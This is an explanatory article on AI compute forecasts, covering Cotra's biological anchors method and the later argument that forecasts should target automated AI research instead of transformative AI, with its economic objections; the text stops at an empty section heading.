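# Compute forecasts aimed at automated AI research instead of transformative AI

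## Compute forecasts and the milestone they first aimed at

A compute forecast estimates how much computation is needed to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with some stated ability, and when somebody could afford that much. Training is the costly stage in which a neural network processes an enormous number of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors. Forecasters measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Totals this large are easier to discuss in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

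The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), soon known as Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI, compared the training of a future AI system with the computation that brains and evolution have performed. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra recalled forecasts from the 1990s, by Ray Kurzweil among others, that predicted human-level AI for the time when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. She thought these forecasts had left out a large part of the cost, because a computer that could run a mind is of little use without the right program, and finding that program also costs money.

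Computation appeals to forecasters because it has a unit, which data and algorithms lack. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a summary of Cotra's method, gives a second, historical reason: many successful deep-learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them.

Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning software with as much effect on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Her numerical test for TAI was that it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in about 2.5 years instead of 25. Because the definition refers only to effects, it avoids the questions of whether the system is one program or many and whether it has feelings. It is also vague about what the system can do, as Cotra conceded to Filan.

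One cannot estimate the cost of training an effect, so she instead estimated the cost of training a single model that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it. She used the year in which someone could afford to train that model as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. That year could be too late, because a collection of specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, or too early, because a shortage of data or suitable training environments might delay TAI even after the computation became affordable.

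The calculation starts with an estimate of the FLOP that training would require with 2020 methods, then lowers that figure each year as algorithms improve. It separately multiplies the FLOP that a dollar buys by the largest budget anyone would put into one training run, which gives the FLOP available for that run. The forecast date is the year in which the available FLOP, which grows over time, reaches the requirement. Cotra used a probability distribution for the requirement, so her result was a probability for each year.

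### The training requirement

For a neural network the formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and D is the number of data points. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. A person reads three or four words in a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words.

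Cotra based F on the brain's computation, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put at very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He reasoned that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. Cotra multiplied his estimate by ten, to a central value of 10¹⁶, because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compared cameras with eyes). She also allowed that a transformative model might need somewhat less than the full range of human abilities, which would lower the figure.

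D depends on the number of parameters, P. Judging from existing networks, a model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain. Cotra estimated D from P using a scaling law, a relation fitted to the behaviour of existing networks, in which D is about 1,700 × P^0.8. Doubling the parameters therefore raises the data requirement by roughly three quarters.

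Cotra's report applies the formula to a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that this would take a network larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and that one fair trial lasts an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Under the scaling law, training would then take about 65 billion trials. Multiplying the FLOP per second by the seconds per trial and the number of trials gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She found it unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model, given how little it would be worth.

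The hour in that example is the effective horizon length, H, which is how long a model has to act or think before there is useful feedback on whether it did well. Each such stretch counts as one data point. The stretch is about a word for a model that predicts the next word, and could be ten minutes for one that plays StarCraft and learns only at the end whether it won. For an animal under natural selection, it is the years until the animal has or has not reproduced. Because H multiplies everything else, moving from one-second to one-hour feedback multiplies the training compute by 3,600. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible.

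Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly networks learn. GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra argued that a model that transforms the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she did not expect researchers to write a training rule that good by hand. Training would instead have to produce a network with its own, better way of learning, a process researchers call meta-learning. Evolution did this for animals over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take about as long as one of those generations to tell which of two similar learners is better.

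There are decent reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human experts can reward each sensible step without waiting for the outcome. Long reasoning may break into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes in games of about twenty minutes, largely because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

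Most real tasks mix skills of many lengths, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. In one simple model that Cotra tried, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. Cotra leaned towards long horizons when she began and finished very unsure. She noticed that people who disagreed about the date of TAI often disagreed about the effective horizon too.

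Cotra therefore kept three versions of the neural-network estimate, with horizons centred on about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. Putting the central values of F and D into the formula with a 32-second horizon gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP. She combined whole probability distributions rather than central values, and her median for that case is lower, about 10³¹ FLOP. The other three anchors use different comparisons.

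| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network of roughly brain size, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after a year or more | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network of roughly brain size, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
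| Long horizon | Network of roughly brain size, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this by about three orders of magnitude, mainly because artificial networks need much more data than a child does. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the combined computation of all the ancestors alive at any one time. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm.

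She also reasoned that if a few million dollars of training were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already. So she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what the StarCraft program AlphaStar had used, and lowered the probability of requirements between there and 10²⁷ FLOP. This affected the lifetime anchor most, removing about 30% of its distribution.

The weights are judgement calls, and most of the criticism Cotra received was about them. She told Filan that weighting all six anchors equally left the chance of TAI within 30 years much the same but substantially changed the chance within five or ten years. This is awkward because Open Philanthropy cared most about the early years. Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report.

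### From a requirement to a date

Affordability depends on three factors, the first of which is better algorithms. For most anchors, Cotra assumed that the training requirement would halve every two to three years, up to a maximum reduction that varied by anchor and was a factor of 1,000 for the medium horizon. Her main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks and found that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at that benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards reducing the compute a transformative model needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints the passage, in which Cotra admits she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. The forecast's largest error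 later proved to be in this component.

For hardware prices, Cotra took 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as the 2020 figure, which she called optimistic even for a well-optimised training run. According to Epoch AI's summary, her projection has the price of computation halving about every 2.5 years and levelling off after a total improvement of six orders of magnitude. At that rate, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.

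The last part is the budget. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, when the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, and then to double every two years. She capped it at 1% of the annual output of the largest national economy, citing the Manhattan Project as one precedent. Once spending reached the cap, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

If the requirement in 2025 is 10³¹ FLOP, for example, it is 25,000 times the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that a billion-dollar budget buys. Over the next ten years, the price of computation halves four times, which multiplies the compute available by 16, and the budget doubles five times, which multiplies it by another 32. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, they reduce it by a factor of 16. Together these changes shrink the gap by a factor of about 8,200, so by 2035 the requirement is only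 three times what the budget buys. The budget covers the requirement in 2036, when it is still well under the cap.

At that pace, each OOM added to the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven OOMs apart, which amounts to nearly two decades, and more in practice because the larger requirements run into the limits on spending and algorithmic progress. Over the whole distribution, the procedure gave a median date of about 2050, as Cotra recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

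Instead of lowering the requirement each year, a forecaster can hold it at its 2020 level and count gains from algorithms as growth in supply. Supply is then measured in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, relative to a base year. If the algorithms of some later year need a quarter of the FLOP that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, then 10²⁷ FLOP in that year count as 4 × 10²⁷ in effective terms. Supply still meets the requirement on the same date. Effective compute is more convenient for studying what makes it grow, and later forecasters mostly use it.

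### The ability behind the number

Cotra's definition of TAI involved growth, but she told Filan that the model she had in mind was a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. That would be enough for TAI, and perhaps slightly more than enough. A real transformative model might have gaps in some areas and be superhuman in others.

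In the report, Cotra described two ways such a model could speed up growth tenfold. It might automate a wide range of jobs at once, or it might be an "automated scientist/engineer" that could do the hardest parts of research and absorb new ideas quickly. The second kind of model would have to accelerate research and development by much more than ten times, so that a technology such as atomically precise manufacturing or whole brain emulation could arrive within a couple of years and raise the growth rate. Scientific research was therefore part of the target from the beginning, as a route to economic growth. Cotra thought both kinds of model would need to learn efficiently in areas their training data had not covered, and that an automated scientist would have to do so with very little help, because human scientists could not keep up.

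The growth test has almost no effect on the arithmetic. None of F, H and D refers to the economy, and Epoch AI suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition of TAI. The estimate depends much more on picturing TAI as a model with roughly human breadth that learns as efficiently as a human. That picture is why the network has to be about as large as a brain, and it is the main argument for long horizons.

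In 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Bio Anchors, focused on a narrower target he called PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. The term covers AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This target no longer requires economic growth or the ability to do most jobs, so a system could meet it without being able to sell insurance or run a school.

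PASTA was still a high bar because it covers every science. Karnofsky suggested it might require, for example, learning a field from teachers and textbooks as effectively as a student does, and then advancing that field. He also kept Cotra's estimates unchanged, with a model ten times the size of a human brain and training tasks on which each try takes days, weeks or months. He estimated that such a training run would cost around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. The narrower target did not lower the estimates, perhaps unsurprisingly, since original research was already among the most demanding things on Cotra's list.

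Karnofsky saw that the forecast date might be too late, because AI well short of PASTA could earn a great deal of money or help researchers make computation cheaper and more efficient. Either would bring the full training run within reach sooner. Bio Anchors did not model this effect, and its halving times stayed the same however capable AI became. This simplification mattered much more once Cotra turned in 2022 to AI that automates AI research.

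## Why automating AI research was argued to be enough

In August 2022, Cotra published an update explaining why she now expected transformative AI sooner. Her top-ranked reason was that AI might not have to do as much as she had thought. She was now inclined to think that automating most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, if it made AI progress many times faster, and that AI need not match a remote worker across the board.

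Cotra represented the difference as two chains of cause and effect. In the old chain, AI automates science, which in effect gives the world a huge number of scientists, and technological progress speeds up further progress. In the new chain, AI first automates AI research. AI progress then speeds up further AI progress, producing much better AI that automates science, and from there the two chains are identical. She thought the new chain would "make the world crazy almost as quickly".

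This argument therefore treats automated AI research as a cause of economic transformation. A company might reach the milestone in a year when the economy grew by 2% and almost nobody outside the industry had lost a job to AI. Cotra claims that the transformation would follow soon afterwards. AI could also transform the economy by taking over ordinary jobs one after another while people continued to do the AI research.

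### The ten-year example

Cotra illustrated the argument with what she called an oversimplification. Suppose human researchers need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly get AI developers that make the field progress ten times faster, they need about one year. The wait is the remaining time divided by the speed-up, so a twofold speed-up would leave five years. Both the ten years and the speed-up are assumptions, and the wait is equally sensitive to each.

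| Work remaining at the human pace | Wait at 2 times the pace | Wait at 3 times the pace | Wait at 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 30 years | 15 years | 10 years | 3 years |

Even a modest speedup saves a lot of time. Doubling the pace cuts a ten-year wait by five years, while going from a 3x to a 10x speedup cuts it by only another 2.3. But Cotra was proposing that a forecaster could aim at automated AI research and treat transformation as close behind, which requires the remaining gap to be short. A one-year gap makes this reasonable because the dates are so uncertain anyway, but if the gap is five or fifteen years, the forecaster has to estimate it too.

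The speed-up could be gradual. If AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in the first year, triples it in the second and multiplies it by five in the third, researchers make ten years of progress in three. Cotra expected something closer to this than to the sudden arrival of AI developers in her example.

### An old idea with a new starting point

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later recast this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*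 as a question about returns, asking how much additional intelligence a mind gains by investing the intelligence it has in improving itself.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than people at everything, so it offers no easier milestone. In Cotra's version, AI first becomes good at designing AI, and its other intellectual abilities follow from that. She credited this lower bar to discussions with the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, among others. She also credited Shulman with the related point that a forecast should make research progress depend on the effort put into it, and that AI might supply some of that effort before it was transformative.

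By 2025 the claim was familiar enough for economists to question it in a paper's title. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) began with a quoted prediction that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough—enough to kick off intense feedback loops".

Whether automating AI research is enough depends on four premises. AI research must be easier to automate than work in general, automating it must multiply the pace of AI progress, the faster pace must last until AI has general ability, and general ability must change the world quickly. People who accept one of these premises often reject another.

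### Is AI research easier to automate than everything else?

By definition, AI that can do all research can do AI research, so the narrower ability cannot come later. How much earlier it comes is an open question. Cotra expected a real gap, because she thought a smaller model with quicker feedback in training could do the narrower job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, adds practical reasons to expect a gap. AI research and development (R&D) happens mostly on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have knowledge of their own work, and data on it, that nobody else has.

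A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update questioned whether there is a gap between automating AI research and transformative AI. Cotra had written that she did not expect AI to become general in a sudden jump, by stumbling on a "deep core of intelligence". The commenter replied that the ability to automate AI development seemed a central example of such a core, because it makes so many other abilities far easier to attain. If that is right, automating AI research is not an easier milestone, since AI would need the general ability before it could do this supposedly narrow job.

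Cotra disagreed, saying that the coding models of 2022 could already help a little with some parts of a researcher's work. She expected later models to take over more and harder parts. This might happen fast, but she did not expect a long quiet period before "something snaps into place".

The four years since then seem to fit her description better. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI R&D tasks that take an expert seconds, according to Chan and colleagues, and by September 2026 they could complete tasks that take hours or days. They still failed at some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve. So AI has taken over the work piece by piece. The last pieces, such as judging which line of research is worth a year's effort, may require abilities that would carry over to every other field. In that case, progress toward the milestone would be easier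 only until near the end.

### How much faster would research go?

Cotra wrote of automating "most of the tasks" and of accelerating progress "manyfold", but automating most tasks does not guarantee a manyfold acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The forum post *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this rule to knowledge work. If a fifth of the work has to stay with people, the overall gain cannot exceed a factor of 5, and if a tenth does, the limit is 10.

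Under this rule, automating 60% of AI research, which is most of it, speeds research up by a factor of 2.5 at best. Cotra's factor of 10 requires automating at least 90%, and even then only if AI does its share instantly. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people did, research as a whole becomes about 5.3 times as fast. The post's author found that the published estimates of the human share all come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none measures the minimum share the work requires. In a similar economic model by Benjamin Jones (2025), the acceleration of any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

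The argument for a large factor is mostly about the number of workers. An AI company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper estimated that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and that if these AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. They also suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the field had a tenth of its present researchers, so it would be odd if adding a great many more made no difference.

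A thousand times as many researchers would speed up research by less than a thousand times, though, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. A large training run can take three months or more, so a one-year wait leaves time for at most four in a row. Companies can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either will go. Another commenter on Cotra's update thought that computing power limits experiments more than staff does, which would hold down the speedup however many researchers there were.

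Both sides' figures are compatible because they describe different degrees of automation. Cotra and Piper assumed that AI replaces every employee, so under Amdahl's law only computing and waiting time would limit the speed-up. Cotra's 2022 milestone was lower, and the work still done by humans would matter a great deal. A forecaster who sets an easier milestone can therefore count on only a smaller speed-up from reaching it.

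### Would the faster pace last?

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with economic models in which AI improves the algorithms that improve AI. Progress need not accelerate even when AI can do all the research, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or some other input may run short.

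Cotra's argument can still hold in that case, because it does not need each gain to bring on the next one faster. The pace only has to stay high until researchers have done the ten years' worth of work. If it starts at ten times the human pace and then declines steadily, halving every year, the work still takes only about 1.7 years. If it starts at three times the human pace and declines at the same rate, it is back to normal after about 19 months, with less than three years' worth of work done, and the full ten years' worth takes 8.7 years. The argument can therefore withstand a large later slowdown only if the initial speed-up is large.

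If automating AI research makes progress accelerate, the wait for transformative AI shortens further, but opinion is divided on whether it will. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress. AI can also help design better chips and manufacture more of them. Forethought estimates a probability of about 65% that the chip design loop would be enough by itself, and about 80% for the manufacturing loop. Both would take longer to start than the software loop, because a company can redeploy improved software almost at once.

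Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how far AI is from this point, measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or computation, each point gained on the index would have to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They used engineers' reports of how much faster they work to make a rough estimate of the actual gain, which is about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents and has been rising. They stress that both the model and the data are very uncertain.

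The pace could also hold up but lead to something less useful than an AI scientist. A third commenter on the 2022 update granted that machine learning has a clearly defined set of things to try, such as small changes to a network's architecture or to the rule that adjusts its parameters, and that AI could search through them by brute force. But the commenter thought these might be only the easiest improvements. AI that makes scientific discoveries might require a new way of learning from far fewer examples, and it is much less clear where to look for that. The commenter asked what evidence there was that small changes would ever add up to a tenfold gain in efficiency.

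Cotra gave a partial answer in her update. She expected AI to learn new skills much more efficiently one day, either through meta-learning or because somebody writes a better learning algorithm. She thought this would probably come after fairly inefficient coding models had accelerated AI research enormously, so AI would be able to help with the hard invention. She offered no evidence that the tweaks go far enough to produce that sequence.

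Cunningham and colleagues make the commenter's worry more precise. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient, and the acceleration ends as a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and least with new architectures, where checking takes many.

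They also separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable to the rest of the economy. AI research can keep accelerating even if only the narrow abilities improve. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at optimising AI, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while its broad abilities improve at roughly the old rate. This would threaten Cotra's chain more seriously than a gradual slowdown, because the ten years of work would go into narrow abilities instead of broad ones.

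### Would general ability change the world quickly?

This premise was also part of the old chain, and Cotra gave no new argument for it in 2022. She described it more fully in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects that once AI does AI research so well that human help would only slow it down, there will be systems that can learn skills such as controlling robots, mining and making semiconductors from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be to put AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate, until it could run everything needed to produce more AI, from power plants to chip factories, without people.

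In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra guessed that this might take a year or two after AI becomes better than the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely on a computer. She thought robotics was progressing quickly for the same reasons as language models, namely larger networks and more data.

Few economists would accept such a schedule. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said opinions ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth at the peak to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra traced the disagreement to two readings of history. Economists who expect little change point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, through electrification, radio, television and the computer, none of which shows up as a rise in the rate. People who expect a lot of change look back over thousands of years, in which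 growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year to 2%. They explain that rise as a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. They think AI and robots that can build more AI and robots would start a similar loop. Cotra said she was partial to the second reading.

Some doubts concern how long physical and social processes take. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, an idea he debated with Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car has to fail on real roads before it can learn from those failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself going if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent,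 while Lee thinks it may never come. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments take time, special materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations.

Governments might also intervene. One commenter on Cotra's update compared AI with nuclear power and human cloning, which states regulate tightly, and noted that chip factories are expensive and easy to control. A 20-year delay from regulation would matter more than most of the factors in the forecasts.

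These objections count heavily against a quick rise in economic growth, which was Cotra's test for TAI in 2020, but much less against the earlier links. A forecaster could accept every objection and still believe that automated AI research would lead to superhuman software within a year or two, with factories and economic growth lagging far behind.

### Broad automation or research automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a quite different order of events in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They agreed that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would be very valuable and probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they denied that research would be the most valuable use of a technology that could automate it, or the first large one.

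Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett estimated that public and private R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth. About half came from capital, meaning more and better equipment for each worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett reasoned that if the aim is to produce economic value, one should automate the work the economy pays the most for, which is ordinary work.

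They then argued that research is hard to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve handling samples and equipment, coordinating people or keeping a long project on course. AI that could do all this could already do most other jobs, so they expected automation to spread through a large part of the workforce before it took over research. They also doubted that AI could accelerate its own development for long through software alone, mainly because of the need for experiments. They called the alternative a "general automation explosion". This view goes with a slower timetable, and Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

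Growth theory gives this view some support. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard models generally produce explosive growth once AI can flexibly replace human labour, because an economy can then reinvest its output in labour as well as machines. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics literature, conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating R&D would accelerate the transformation but might not produce it alone.

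But in Cotra's chain, automated research soon leads to wider automation, since its purpose is to produce AI that can do everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a case between automating research alone and automating everything. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth rose without limit within six years. On these assumptions, a little automation elsewhere is enough, although the wait is much longer than in Cotra's example.

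In *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, an author who professed to know less about the subject than Epoch's staff gave several reasons why AI research might be automated early, even among jobs that people do entirely on computers. The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very well paid. In research, unlike surgery, a few brilliant ideas can make up for many bad ones, which suits AI that is clever before it is reliable. And few rules require a human to do the work. The author added that a country competing with others might care more about AI, chips and weapons than about total output, and that Erdil and Barnett had left out the loop in which AI improves chip technology. A commenter below the reply complained that Erdil and Barnett had treated tasks as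 either automated or not and had neglected people and AI working together. The commenter also thought it too early to conclude anything from the small effect of coding assistants on research, because the assistants had only recently become really good.

Much of the dispute doesn't affect Cotra's argument. The share of past growth that came from R&D bears on where AI will earn its money, and she could concede that point, since an AI scientist's successors might well spend most of their time on ordinary work. Her argument fails if Erdil and Barnett are right that software progress will soon stall, or that AI will take over research only after most other jobs. Their evidence for the second claim is weak for AI research, the case that matters most, because AI researchers don't spend their days handling toxic materials and tissue samples as medical scientists do. AI research does, however, demand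 long-term planning and good judgement about what to try.

Events up to 2026 also fit the forum reply better on this point. By then, models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the economic effects as muted. Meanwhile, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build AI.

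## How the easier milestone lowers the training compute required

A forecaster who aims at automated AI research can lower two inputs to Cotra's training formula, model size and effective horizon length. Cotra lowered both in 2022, when she concluded that a smaller model with quicker feedback would be enough.

Model size affects training compute in two ways. A smaller model performs fewer FLOP on each piece of data, and it also needs less data because it has fewer parameters. Cotra estimated that changing the model's computation per subjective second by one OOM changes the training requirement by about two OOMs. The horizon enters the formula only once, but Cotra's range for it ran from a second to several years, so shortening it could reduce the requirement more.

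### Why the horizon had been hours long

Even in 2020, Cotra thought that feedback within seconds or minutes could train useful models. She guessed that such models could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of paid work. Her examples included customer service and programming. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but much of the training would go into writing sensible English, where feedback comes with every word, and the right reply often doesn't depend on how the call ends. In programming, TabNine, a code-completion tool, had trained on about two million files from GitHub and already seemed a little useful. Cotra suggested improving such models by rewarding code that runs and passes its tests.

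Cotra did not expect this to be transformative, because such models would lack efficient learning, which she thought required meta-learning. In each round of meta-learning, a model starts from scratch on something hard, such as a new kind of mathematics, learns it and then applies it. The whole attempt counts as one data point. If a person would need several hours to learn the average skill in the training set, the effective horizon is also several hours, unless someone finds a clever shortcut. This reasoning raised her median horizon to multiple subjective hours.

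By 2022 Cotra had seen little evidence that meta-learning was starting to take less compute. Language models could pick up a pattern from a couple of examples, such as English sentences followed by their French translations, but a bilingual person sees that pattern almost at once, so it is a very short learning problem. Some people cited EfficientZero, a program that worked out how a video game behaves from a couple of hours of play, but she pointed out that a person needs perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to grasp such a game. She would have been impressed by a model that trained on several games and could then learn to play a new one decently in a few hours.

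Her estimate fell because she no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability. If their main task is to speed up AI development, they can be slow learners, as long as training has already taught them the job.

### What makes code different

The first argument for programming is that it has a lot of training data. Besides public code, Cotra listed companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, purpose-built exercises and the output of slightly smaller coding models. With enough examples, a network can become a good programmer even if it needs thousands where a person needs one.

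Cotra also argued that most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense present in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it. A model therefore learns more of the work by imitating code than by imitating biology papers. Feedback is quick too, since a short program can be tested within seconds. And Cotra expected the first useful research models to stay close to what they had seen in training, so they would not need to learn much on the job.

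One commenter on her update doubted that the right data was plentiful. They thought human labour holds AI progress back mainly in specialised areas, such as hardware development and the algorithms for very large training runs, and that companies probably keep much of that work private. Millions of public files of ordinary code may not teach a model to do such specialised work. This is less of a problem for leading AI companies than for others, because they can train on their own records.

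### Language models at brain size

Cotra also added an anchor she called "GPT-N", after the series of language models that included GPT-3. It is an estimate of the computation needed to scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

The old short-horizon anchor did not quite cover this case. It ranged from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds and centred on about 32, whereas a language model's horizon is near 1 second. So even the lowest of the three neural-network estimates typically assumed feedback about 30 times slower than a language model's. Cotra knew this in 2020, but it seemed more important once the lower bar had made short horizons more likely in general.

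The anchor allows for training beyond next-word prediction. Cotra thought the most likely approach was a huge run of prediction followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Total compute would stay close to that of the first stage if the second needed many orders of magnitude less data.

The reduction in compute can be worked out from the average time per data point. If one data point in every 10,000 takes 10,000 seconds and the rest take one second, the average is about two seconds, still close to GPT-N's. If one in every 100 takes that long, the average is about 100 seconds, and nearly all the computation goes into the long tasks. Cotra's 2020 report gives a reason why long tasks might stay rare. Suppose a simulated body earns its reward only by walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is complicated, but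 each movement gets prompt feedback. The only long-horizon lesson is to keep going left, which a model may learn from few examples.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a guess at the makeup of training in 2025: perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Companies chose short tasks because they are cheap and easy to grade. A model could not practice a long task, such as founding a business, a billion times a day.

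The mix of prediction and reinforcement learning was already changing, however. GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional prediction. If reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a growing share of the computation, the average horizon rises and the GPT-N anchor becomes too low. The trend may not last, since Redwood expected in early 2026 that most of that year's increase in training compute would go into prediction.

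### The saving in orders of magnitude

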